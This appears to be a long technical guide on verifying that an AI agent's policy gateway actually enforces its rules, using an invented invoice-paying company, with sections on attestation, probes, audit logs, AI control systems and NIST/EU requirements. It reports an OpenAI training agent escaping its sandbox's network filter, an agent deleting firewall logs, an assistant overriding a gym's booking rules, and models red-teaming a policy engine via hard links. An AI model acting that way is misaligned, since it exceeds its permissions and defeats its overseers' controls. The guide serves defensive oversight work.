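| Proof-of-Guardrail | The wrapper, with its guardrail and settings | The request and response (only the response in the demonstration) | Whether the guardrail was right, and what the private agent does |
| Omega | The platform, model, agent and policies | The request, the result and a random number from the user | Whether the policies are good, and what happens inside outside tools |
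| Attestable Audits | The model, the test program and the test questions | The score, and later each prompt and reply | Whether the test was relevant, and which rules limit the agent's actions |

### Proof for the 740-dollar invoice

Suppose the supplier who sent the 740-dollar invoice wants proof that the company's gateway handled it under revision 42. A report from a TEE could provide this, but to check it properly the supplier would need:

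- the gateway's source code and build instructions, or an expected measurement from someone the supplier trusts
- the configuration, including the "enforce" mode, the address of the policy engine and what the gateway does if the engine is down
- the rules in revision 42 and the list of approvers
- the exact request and reply, including the payee, the amount and the supplier's random number.

The report has to include the mode the gateway was in when it made the decision. Leaving out this configuration would be the worst mistake, because a gateway switched to "log only" after startup could present the right measurement and policy and still pay the invoice.

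Proof-of-Guardrail includes its settings in the measured image. This is convenient for a filter that rarely changes, but the company would have to publish a new expected measurement with every policy revision. Omega suits a control plane better because its report lists the policy's digest separately from the platform's.

This invoice would need two reports. The gateway first refers it to a person, so the first report would show only that the payment is waiting. When somebody approves the payment, the gateway would have to issue a second report that identifies the approver and the original request. Otherwise the company could show the supplier a genuine report of the referral even if nobody ever reviewed the payment.

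Even with everything on the list, the supplier might find that the rules are poor. A report would show that the gateway had applied revision 42 correctly, even though that revision has a loophole for split payments. The report would also be valid if a misspelled tool name left a rule with nothing to match.

### If the policy is confidential

The company may not want its suppliers to know the 500-dollar limit, since they could send smaller invoices to avoid review. It could fix this by applying the limit to each supplier's monthly total, which is harder to get around even for someone who knows the rule. It should still keep the names of its approvers private, since publishing them would make the approvers targets for fraud.

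If the company publishes only the policy's digest, suppliers can confirm that the same policy applied to everyone, but they can't read it. However, a supplier who knows everything in the policy except the limit could find the limit by computing the digest for each possible value until one matches. A computer could try every whole-dollar limit up to $10,000 in well under a second. The company can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value to the policy before computing the digest.

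A trusted auditor could read the policy and sign a statement such as "the policy with this digest sends every payment above $1,000 to a person". The supplier would compare the digest in the statement with the one in the gateway's report. The supplier would then know that the limit is no higher than $1,000, but not that it is $500. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft does something related for an AI service on its Azure cloud. Microsoft publishes a list of the versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt it has approved, and users can check reports against that list.

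The company could also replace the auditor with a TEE. A public program inside the TEE would read the secret policy, check whether the limit is at most $1,000, and sign the answer along with the policy's digest. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to models and training data. It proves facts about how a developer trained, modified or tested a model without revealing the model, and it slowed common operations by less than 11%. The verifier still needs a trusted authority to say which measurements correspond to which facts.

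Zero-knowledge proofs need no special hardware. They let someone prove a statement about secret data mathematically, without revealing the data. Running a whole model this way is far too slow for most uses, but comparing an invoice with a limit is a tiny calculation. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses such proofs to show that an agent has permission for an action while keeping the agent's attributes private. It treats evidence of what the agent then did separately, so the supplier would need both that evidence and the proof of permission.

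These proofs also depend on the secret data being correct. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), which reports building and measuring a gateway of this kind, acknowledges that it has to assume the committed values are correct. If someone at the company typed an approver's limit as $1,000 instead of $100, the company could give the supplier a valid proof that the approver was entitled to approve the $740 invoice.

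## If every component matches, is the policy being enforced?

Not necessarily. A digest identifies a file, but a payment can go around that file, or arrive in a form that its rules don't recognise. Suppose the invented company now runs its gateway as 20 replicas (identical copies that share the traffic). The image, the configuration file and the bundle for revision 42 match their approved digests on all 20. The 740-dollar invoice could still go out without approval in any of these ways:

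- The agent has another route. An engineer once gave it a key to the payment system for a test, and the key still works.
- The policy engine returns an error. The configuration tells the gateway to deny payments when the engine is down, but the engine is up, and the gateway's code treats an error as "no objection".
- The rule never matches. An update to the payment tool renames the field `amount` to `total`. Revision 42 refers a payment to a person when its `amount` is above 500, finds no such field and does nothing.
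- One replica has revision 42 on disk but is still applying revision 41 from memory.

To find these failures, the company has to look at what happens to requests.

### Requests that take another route

A safeguard often applies to only one of the ways people can access a system. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. On questions about how to vote, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information a third of the time. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used Claude's developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The researchers said they had compared that interface with the web version and found similar results.

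Both statements could be true if the safeguards were missing on one route and made little difference on the other. The two routes had differed in an earlier election. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic planned to add its election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the developer interface later. A test of either route is therefore weak evidence about the other.

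One remedy is to put the check where every request must pass. OpenAI did this with Control Room, a system it introduced in November 2026 to stop research jobs that go wrong. Researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so OpenAI put the check in the inference engine, the program that produces a model's output. Whenever a job requests output, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI also keeps checking for models run outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The invented company needs a similar search, because inspecting the gateway would not reveal a forgotten key.

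### When part of the control breaks

If Control Room is unavailable, the inference engines deny every request. The Insider reports that at launch this applied only to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and that the company expected to extend it to other research within days. An auditor told that the system "fails closed" would have needed to ask which part of it did. The engines also store permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop it.

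A control can also fail between two parts that each seem sound. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training exploited a gap in its sandbox's network filtering to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring model raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The alert should have stopped the run automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The monitor had worked, so comparing its digest with an approved one would not have revealed the problem. Rehearsing the shutdown, by raising a harmless alert that should stop a test run, might have revealed it.

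### Sending a payment that should not go through

A live probe is a harmless request that the policy must refuse or refer to a person. The invented company could have its agent pay $501 to a supplier account that the company owns. If the gateway requests approval, the rule works for that payment. If the payment goes through without approval, the control has failed, but the company has lost nothing.

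A payment of 501 dollars can distinguish revision 42 from revision 41 because it needs approval under revision 42 but not under revision 41, whose limit was 5,000 dollars. A payment of 6,000 dollars can't, because it would need approval under both. The company should also send a payment of exactly 500 dollars, which must go through without approval, because a gateway that referred every payment to a person would pass the first test.

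Probes should look like ordinary invoices and travel through the agent's real payment tool. If an engineer writes a probe by hand and includes the old `amount` field, the rule will match the probe but still miss every real payment. The gateway also shouldn't be able to recognise probes, since an altered gateway could apply the rules only to them. The approval service can keep the list of probes instead, so that nobody wastes time reviewing them.

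Each probe covers one case, so the company needs more for its other rules and tools, and for routes that should be closed. It could try old keys directly against the payment system and confirm that they fail. It could also make the policy engine behind a test gateway return an error, then check that the gateway holds the payment.

Probes of this kind find only the failures somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes broader testing, in which teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The invented company could similarly ask an agent to get 501 dollars to the test account by any route it can find, though it would want to watch that agent closely.

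### One stale replica in twenty

Suppose one of the 20 replicas is still applying revision 41, and a load balancer sends each request to a replica at random. A single probe has a 5% chance of reaching the stale replica and finding the fault. The chance that *n* independent probes all miss it is 0.95ⁿ.

| Probes | Chance that at least one reaches the stale replica |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
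| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

A 95% chance of catching one stale replica among 20 takes 59 probes, because ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) is about 58.4. Twenty probes would miss it more than a third of the time. Even if all 59 probes pass, the 95% is the chance that they would have caught a single stale replica, not the chance that every replica is up to date.

The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent. Many load balancers keep sending the same client to the same replica, so 59 probes from one client could amount to a single probe.

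If the company sent one random probe an hour, it would take 20 hours on average to find the fault. We assumed earlier that the company gets 30 requests a minute and that one in 50 is a payment above 500 dollars. At that rate, the stale replica would handle about 36 such payments in 20 hours and let through any that were within the old limit.

Probing each replica directly avoids the problem, because 20 probes then cover all 20 replicas. The list of replicas should come from the system that starts them, because the gateway's own console may not list replicas that have lost contact with it. Direct probes skip the load balancer, so the company should still send a few through it.

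### Records that name the policy

For real payments, the gateway can record every decision along with the revision that produced it. These four invented records come from one afternoon:

| Time | Replica | Revision | Payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | 4 | 42 | $612 | Refer to a person |
| 14:02:09 | 13 | 41 | $655 | Allow |
| 14:02:15 | 9 | 42 | $80 | Allow |
| 14:02:31 | 13 | 41 | $95 | Allow |

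Replica 13 is stale. The record of the 95-dollar payment shows this just as well as the record of the 655-dollar one, although both revisions would have allowed the 95-dollar payment. Any request can expose a stale replica, so these records find one much faster than random probes. Each replica handles about three requests every two minutes, so the first record naming revision 41 would typically appear within a minute.

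Mixed revisions are normal for a short time while a new policy spreads. If the engines check for updates every 10 to 20 seconds, a mixture that lasts several minutes should trigger an alert. The engine must supply the revision in each record, and preferably its digest, when it makes the decision. If the logging code copies "42" from a settings file instead, records from a replica still running an older revision will also show 42.

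A revision number can also be correct while the decision is wrong, for example when a gateway uses an old list it built in memory. Replaying the decision can expose this. Tallam's architecture records who delegated the action to whom, the policy clauses that applied and the resulting decision. The engine has no random element, so an auditor can evaluate the same request on another machine and should get the same answer. Tallam argues that this makes even a compromised engine detectable, as long as the records are sound. The proposed records name the clauses but not the policy's revision, which the invented company would have to add. It would also need to keep the approver list as it stood at the time, or the replay could give a different answer because the list had legitimately changed since.

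In Tallam's design, the components that carry out a decision add their own signed reports of whether they did so. For a payment, these reports show whether the gateway held it, separately from the engine's decision to refer it. Under "log only", the engine would decide to refer the payment, but the gateway would not hold it.

The company should then compare the decision records with the payment system's own ledger. If the ledger shows 1,000 payments in a day and the gateway has records for 997 of them, either three payments bypassed the gateway or someone deleted their records.

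### Why a chain can lose its ending

A hash-chained log makes deletions easier to detect because each record includes the digest of the record before it. In a log of five records, altering or deleting record 3 leaves record 4 with a digest that matches no record in the log. But if someone deletes record 5, the remaining four still form a valid chain, because no later record includes record 5's digest.

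Tallam measured the difference in 2,000 trials, each of which deleted one random record from a log. The chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions, and all the ones it missed were at the end of the log. With a signed head (a signed statement of the newest record's digest), the chain detected all 2,000.

The 88.2% detection rate depends on how long the test logs were. A random deletion from a log of *n* records has a 1 in *n* chance of removing the last one, so a miss rate of 11.8% suggests logs of eight or nine records. With a million records, a chain would catch nearly every random deletion. But an intruder would remove the newest records, which describe what they have just done, rather than random ones, and the chain alone would miss that every time.

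A signed head protects only the records that existed when someone signed it. If the company signs a new head every minute, an intruder has up to a minute to remove a record unnoticed. The head should include the time and the number of records, and a missing head should set off an alert.

An intruder who can use the signing key can shorten the log and sign a new head to match. This won't go unnoticed if an outside witness, such as the company's auditor, receives each head as soon as the company signs it. Suppose the witness received a head at noon for 18,000 records. If an intruder later removes the last 50 and signs a head for 17,950, the new head contradicts the one the witness holds. The witness sees only a count and a digest, so it learns nothing about the company's suppliers. If the log is built like a transparency log, the witness can also check that each new version extends the last.

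Witnesses also complicate the routine deletion of old records. A company that deletes records after some years must either keep enough digests to verify the remaining records or, as Tallam notes, accept that nobody can check log entries from before a certain date.

None of this shows that the records are true or that the gateway wrote one for every payment. If a payment bypasses the gateway, the chain, the signed heads and the witness's copies still agree, so the company needs the ledger as well.

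### What Microsoft's toolkit verifies

Some products are meant to do this checking for the operator. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a command, `agt verify`, that grades a deployment from A to F. Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* explains that the command's basic mode loads ten software modules and looks for a named component in each. This shows that the controls are installed, but a deployment that had never loaded a policy would get the same grade. A deployment with only nine of the ten components would still get an A, although the overall result would be a fail.

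The evidence mode is more useful. It reads a manifest, a file in which the deployment lists six facts about itself. With the `--strict` option, the command fails if any of this evidence is missing or weak. All six items are the deployment's own report, but the company could check each one from outside:

| Item in the manifest | An independent check |
|---|---|
| Policy files loaded | Probes at 500 and 501 dollars, and a hardware measurement of the bundle |
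| Rules that deny, or denial by default | A harmless request that no rule permits |
| Tools registered | A comparison with the tools that appear in other systems' logs |
| Destination of the audit log | A search there for the record of a recent probe |
| State of the agents' identities | A request with an expired credential |
| Package versions | Digests taken by the deployment system |

Strict mode should catch honest mistakes, such as forgetting to set up an audit log. It wouldn't catch an altered gateway that wrote a perfect manifest. Microsoft calls the resulting certificate signed, but its sample contains only a SHA-256 digest of the contents, which is a checksum, not a signature.

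The toolkit can also compare 15 of its own source files, and the compiled code of four important functions, including the one that evaluates policies, with an approved baseline. Checking the compiled code can reveal that someone has replaced the policy function in memory with one that always returns "allow", which a digest of the file would miss. The check has to run inside the gateway's process to detect this, because a separate command would load a fresh copy from disk. An intruder who can replace the function in that process could probably replace the checker too. Without a baseline, the tool confirms only that the modules load and their files exist.

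Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* sets stricter rules for software built to the toolkit's specifications. The software has to intercept every tool call before it runs, deny the request if evaluating the policy causes an error, and keep chained records. A supplier claims conformance by passing a published set of tests and naming at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation. Passing those tests is good evidence about the software, but the tests wouldn't detect the forgotten key at the invented company, because that key belongs to one deployment.

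The highest level also requires a hardware measurement from a production or staging run. A related format, TRACE, combines the policy version, the hardware measurement and a transcript of tool calls in one signed record, then adds it to a public log. This would come closer to what the company's auditor wants. However, it would depend on hardware whose reports researchers have forged, and the transcript would omit any payment that bypassed the gateway.

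### A proof about the engine

A mathematical proof can cover every possible sequence of requests, while tests cover only examples. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine for coding agents that they wrote in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

When an agent proposes a command, Tether runs it in a disposable layer over the file system and holds any network requests until it has checked them. It observes which files and addresses the command touches, translates these into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", and applies the policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether keeps the results. Otherwise it discards them.

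The engine also tracks where sensitive data goes. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report's file, and tries the identical upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second because the file now contains confidential data.

The team proved that seven properties of a 24-rule policy hold for sequences of actions of any length. One is that an agent that starts without data marked secret never receives any. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checked them, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. If a property is false, the team looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it. A similar tool for payments could help the invented company. It should fail to prove that no invoice receives more than 500 dollars without approval, and could produce the two 400-dollar payments that revision 42 allows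 as a counterexample.

In tests on recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy, Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

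Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other fall outside that scope because they require judgement about content. For example, no engine of this kind can recognise a malicious edit to a file that the agent is allowed to change. The team also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so it might do less well on unfamiliar tasks.

The proofs assume that an attacker can't bypass or alter the engine. They cover only what the engine does with the actions it receives, so they can't rule out bugs in how Tether translates commands into those actions. The team tested that translation but didn't prove it correct. When the team told a model to get around an early version, 40% of its attacks succeeded. For example, the translator didn't handle hard links, which give one file a second name. By the third version, none of the attacks worked.

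A proof also doesn't establish which engine is running. To apply one to replica 13 this afternoon, the company would need provenance linking the replica's image to the proved source code, and remote attestation showing that the replica loaded that image with the proved policy. It would still need probes and the ledger to show that payments pass through the replica. Some of Tether's results hold for any policy, such as the guarantee that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial. But the proofs of the seven safety properties cover only the policy the team examined, so anyone who changes a rule has to prove them again.

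### Checking behaviour instead of code

Li and colleagues built AEGIS for shared supercomputers. It checks an agent's actions against limits drawn from the agent's task. These limits include which files the agent may open, which network addresses it may contact and how much data it may send.

In AEGIS, a program on each machine monitors the agent's calls to the operating system and sends the verifier a signed summary every second. AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, suspend its job or end it, depending on how serious the violation is. The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one writes to a file and another soon reads it, they may be passing data, even though each looks harmless alone.

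The team tried four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds. Before detection, the agents had typically sent out 50 to 519 bytes, which is little data but enough for a password.

AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions, but a sample that small is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 7% (at 95% confidence). In a separate controlled test, AEGIS missed one of four attacks unless the team turned on a list of known attack patterns, which is off by default.

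AEGIS enforces only the limits that someone has written, so a forbidden action that nobody listed doesn't count as a violation. It also trusts the operating system's kernel, and it detects violations only after they happen.

The invented company could apply the same idea by running a separate program that watches the payment system's ledger and raises an alert for any payment above 500 dollars that lacks an approval. This would expose all four of the failures at the start of this section even if every digest matched, but only after the money had left. The program would also give no warning of a broken gateway until a large enough invoice arrived, whereas a 501-dollar probe could reveal the fault before then.

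## Who should be able to change the controls, and what do standards require?

Most of the checks described so far compare what is running with an approved value, so anyone who can change that value can make an altered gateway pass. For example, an intruder could add the digest of the "log only" configuration to the verifier's list of reference values. The gateway loads that configuration, the hardware measures it correctly, the verifier finds the digest on its list, and the payment system accepts the gateway's requests. The 740-dollar invoice then goes through without approval, even though every check worked.

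Verification therefore requires trusting whoever approves the reference values, rather than the machines. This is usually an improvement, because dozens of engineers may be able to reach the invented company's gateways, while only a handful of people need the power to approve changes. But those people's credentials become the most valuable ones for an attacker to steal.

### Author, approver and deployer

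The company should give three jobs to different people. The author writes a new policy revision, the approver decides whether it should take effect and signs its digest, and the deployer delivers it to the gateways.

A dishonest author can only propose a harmful rule and hope the approver misses it. A dishonest deployer can withhold an update or offer an old one, which version numbers and expiry times should expose. An approver who can also write rules is more dangerous because they could sign a harmful rule without anyone else reading it. The signing system should therefore reject any approval from the change's author. If the release process automatically sends each new digest to the verifier, nobody needs permission to edit the reference values by hand.

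The list of approvers for policy changes needs stronger protection than an ordinary rule, because anyone who can add a name to it can approve everything else. Changing the list could require several signatures from keys the company keeps offline.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of security measures from the US standards institute NIST, describes "dual authorization". Two people must approve and implement a change, and both need enough expertise to judge whether it is correct. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation also adds risk, because each extra approver is another person whose credentials an intruder could steal.

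### Two accounts are not two people

In the October attack on LiteLLM, a single intruder used two engineers' accounts to start and approve the release. The company had relaxed its rule on who could publish days earlier.

Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance each year of stealing any one engineer's credentials. If thefts are independent, the chance of stealing two particular engineers' credentials in the same year is 0.04%. But if both engineers' tokens are stored on the same platform, an intruder who breaks into it gets both, and requiring a second approval adds almost no protection.

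The company can make the approvals more independent by requiring each person to confirm on their own device with a physical security key. The device should display the digest and the changes, so that malware on the author's computer can't alter what the approver sees. An administrator who can reset both people's passwords and register new keys for them can give both approvals, so resetting an approver's account should also take two people.

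### An emergency on a Friday afternoon

Suppose the service that the company's staff use to approve payments goes down at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and a haulage firm won't release a delivery until it receives $2,900. An engineer could open the gateway's management interface and switch the mode to "log only", but this would let through every other payment as well as the haulage firm's. If nobody remembered to switch the mode back until 9 a.m. on Monday, and requests continued at 30 a minute with one in 50 above $500, about 2,340 payments would skip approval.

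A temporary policy can solve the same problem with much less exposure:

1. The engineer copies revision 42 and adds one rule, which allows payment of that invoice to the account already on file until 8 p.m. This becomes revision 43.
2. The finance manager on call checks the invoice, reads the added rule and signs the revision. The signed record includes the manager's name, the reason and the expiry time.
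3. The release process sends the new digest to the verifier, so gateways running revision 43 still pass their checks.
4. The engineer sends a 501-dollar probe to the test account and confirms that the gateway still holds it.
5. At 8 p.m. the added rule stops matching, and the rest of the policy stays in force.
6. On Monday, someone who wasn't involved checks in the ledger that the firm received one payment. Revision 44 then removes the expired rule.

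The expiry time belongs in the rule itself because an engine may check a bundle's expiry time only when loading it, as agentkernel does. The rule is still worth deleting afterwards, since Knight Capital's losses came from a function it had stopped using but never deleted.

| | Signed temporary policy | Unsigned manual edit |
|---|---|---|
| Payments affected | One invoice | Every payment above $500 |
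| Approver | A named finance manager | Possibly nobody |
| End | 8 p.m., without further action | Whenever somebody remembers |
| Result of the integrity checks | The gateways match an approved digest | The gateways have drifted, if a check covers the mode |
| Evidence on Monday | The rule, the reason, the signature and the payment | A logged mode change, if the interface keeps a log |

The manual edit also conflicts with any automatic repair tool, which the engineer would have to suspend first. If deploying a signed change takes hours, staff will learn to disable the checks whenever something urgent happens.

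FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026), from the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, favours redeploying version-controlled resources over editing them directly "wherever reasonable". This leaves room for some manual edits, but FedRAMP also expects providers to log and monitor their changes.

### When a harmful rule has to go within minutes

Suppose revision 45 contains a mistake that lets every payment through. The agent makes a payment above $500 about 0.6 times a minute. About 27 of these payments will go out unapproved if the engineer on call needs 45 minutes to find a second approver, compared with about two if the engineer can act alone within three minutes.

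One solution is to make controls easier to tighten than to loosen. Any engineer on call could pause all payments, but resuming them would take two people. Someone who stole an engineer's account could then stop payments, which would be disruptive but easier to repair than payments to a thief. This arrangement suits invoices but would be a poor choice for an agent that orders medicines for a hospital, where stopping all orders could do more harm than a bad rule.

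Going back to the previous policy is often better than stopping everything, and NIST's catalogue includes keeping earlier configurations for this purpose. But a gateway protected against rollback attacks will reject revision 44 once it has accepted 45. When approving revision 45, the approvers could also sign a revision 46 that contains 44's rules and is valid for one day. The engineer could then deploy it alone. They shouldn't prepare such a revision when the change is meant to remove somebody's access, because deploying it would restore that access.

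### When an AI agent writes or deploys the rules

The company might ask an agent to turn the finance team's instructions into policy rules. This is reasonable if a person approves the rules and the agent can't alter the tests. An agent could also deploy policies, as long as the gateways accept only bundles that people have signed.

Review may become the weak point. If the agent proposes 40 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to read properly, the approver needs nearly seven hours a day, and may start skimming and approving changes with very little judgement. A second agent can help find mistakes, but two copies of the same model may be misled by the same text, so a person should still make the final decision about the control plane's own rules.

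On May 1, 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). The guidance says that agents should not change their own privileges, write to their logs or override their guardrails, and that people should decide in advance which actions need human approval. In one of its examples, someone asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

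The same reasoning suggests keeping these permissions away from any agent that works on the control plane:

- approving or signing a policy, or choosing who may do so
- changing reference values or the verifier's settings
- changing the gateway's mode or using the emergency route
- granting privileges to itself or to agents it creates
- deleting or editing decision records.

Indirect access also matters, as it did in LiteLLM's October attack. An agent that can edit the build workflow or reset an approver's password can do more than its listed permissions show.

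Such an agent doesn't have to be malicious. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report of an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The user wanted a class but hadn't approved either action.

### What the NIST controls cover

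US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their information systems, and cloud providers that serve them meet a selection of its controls through FedRAMP. For most other companies, SP 800-53 is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

Five controls in the NIST catalogue directly concern whether software and policies are unaltered. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* and *System and Information Integrity (SI)* reproduce the official text.

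| Control | Binary | Configuration file | Policy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7: detect unauthorised changes and respond | Covered as software, if the organisation lists it | Depends on the organisation's list | Could count as software or information, but the text doesn't say |
| CM-3: review, approve and record changes | Covered, if the organisation puts such changes under control | Covered on the same condition; NIST mentions settings | Depends on whether the organisation treats a rule change as a controlled change |
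| CM-5: restrict who can make changes | Covered | Covered as part of the system | Probably covered as part of the system |
| CM-6: choose strict settings, approve exceptions and monitor changes | Covers its settings, not its code | Covered | Arguable, since a spending limit is a setting that affects security |
| CM-14: block components without an approved signature | Covered, if the organisation lists it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

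CM-6 requires the most restrictive settings that operations allow, with documented approval for any exception. For the gateway's mode, "enforce" would be the normal setting, and "log only" would need that approval.

SI-7's coverage is least certain for policy sets. NIST's discussion of the control, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7*, lists operating systems and applications as examples of software, and personal data and security metadata as examples of information. A bundle of rules that a program downloads every few seconds doesn't clearly fit either category. The company should resolve this by naming its policy bundles and approver lists in its own documents. Organisations have to specify many such details themselves anyway, as the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) does for that department.

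SI-7 also has optional additions called enhancements. The first, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, requires integrity checks at startup, at chosen events or at chosen intervals. Others call for automatic alerts, an automatic response (such as a shutdown), cryptographic checks, verification of the boot process, and authentication of software before installation.

FedRAMP's selection leaves some surprising gaps. It sorts services into classes, and Class D has the most requirements.

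| Requirement | FedRAMP classes that include it |
|---|---|
| CM-5 and CM-6 | B, C and D |
| CM-3, SI-7 and scheduled integrity checks | C and D |
| CM-14, automatic alerts and automatic responses to integrity failures | D |
| Blocking changes until designated approvers agree | D |
| Dual authorization for changes | None |
| SI-7's enhancements on cryptographic detection and boot verification | None |

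So a service could meet every Class D requirement without having two people authorise each change. For CM-14, FedRAMP also accepts weaker cryptographic checks, including plain hashes, where signatures are unavailable.

Classes C and D also include control CM-4(2), which requires checking that the affected controls still work as intended after a change. The 501-dollar probe would be good evidence of compliance.

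### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or EU AI Act, is binding law, but the duties discussed here apply only to high-risk AI systems. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would be, so suppose the company also uses the same gateway for recruitment.

| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open for the three artefacts |
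|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications | Whether each new build, mode change or policy revision is an event to record |
| 15, cybersecurity | The system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance | Whether a separate gateway is part of the system, and whether its files need signatures |
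| 72, post-market monitoring | The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs and check that it still complies | Whether that data has to identify the software and policy versions in force |

None of these articles requires a digest of a binary, configuration file or policy set. Article 15 very likely covers a gateway that the provider includes in its product. It is less clear whether it covers a gateway that a customer adds later.

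The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 12 and 15 until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's listed high-risk areas, which include recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety law.

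Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the amended timetable doesn't postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Systems already on the market before the new dates generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

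A high-risk system can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by satisfying the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under certain conditions. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, a copy of part of the Act, sets out those conditions. The Act may be more useful to an auditor here because its requirements expressly include protecting programs and configuration from unauthorised modification.

For the systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect information. If the company's console showed revision 42 while replica 13 was applying revision 41, an answer copied from the console would be wrong, and the company could be fined for it.

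### Advice and a proposal

The six agencies' guidance is advice, and its disclaimer describes the material as general. Its recommendations match the three artefacts only loosely. For binaries, it recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. For configuration, it recommends that organisations audit identities and privileges for drift. For policy sets, the closest recommendation is to apply cryptographic integrity checks to an agent's task definitions and constraints.

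Much of this concerns the agent rather than the software that governs it, so the company would have to extend the same checks to its gateway and policy engine. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices may not qualify, especially since in one of the agencies' scenarios an attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments.

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a regular cryptographic certificate of how well an organisation governs its AI. It would rate eight areas, including access control and logging, as "documented", "operational" or "adversarial-ready", and the overall rating would normally be the lowest of the eight. The proposal sensibly compares what an organisation declares with records of what its systems did. But none of the eight areas lists a digest of the gateway or policy engine as evidence, and the same false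 evidence would produce the same certificate every time.

The document is an Internet-Draft that one person submitted, and no IETF group has adopted it. It expires on February 13, 2027, and its terms allow it to be cited only as work in progress. A supplier that claims to meet "the IETF standard" because it follows this draft is mistaken.

### Evidence for an auditor

Neither the NIST controls nor the three AI Act articles prescribe one form of proof. These are reasonable choices for the invented company:

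| Requirement | Evidence worth accepting | Evidence that is too weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approved changes (CM-3, CM-5) | A signature on the exact digest, and records showing that two people confirmed it on their own devices | A ticket marked "approved" |
| Approved settings (CM-6) | The mode in each replica's memory, and a count of changes since it started | The configuration file in the repository |
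| Signed components (CM-14) | A test in which the cluster refused an unsigned image | A supplier's statement that it signs releases |
| Integrity (SI-7) | A recent hardware report, and an alert that staff triggered with a harmless change | A dashboard without alerts |
| Logging (Article 12) | Decision records that name the policy's digest and agree with an outside record, such as the payment ledger | Log entries that the company selected |

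The auditor should pick several replicas and past dates, find out which image, settings and policy were in force, and ask the company for the approval behind each one. If the auditor instead starts with the approved changes and checks whether each reached production, every one could pass while an unapproved change goes unnoticed.
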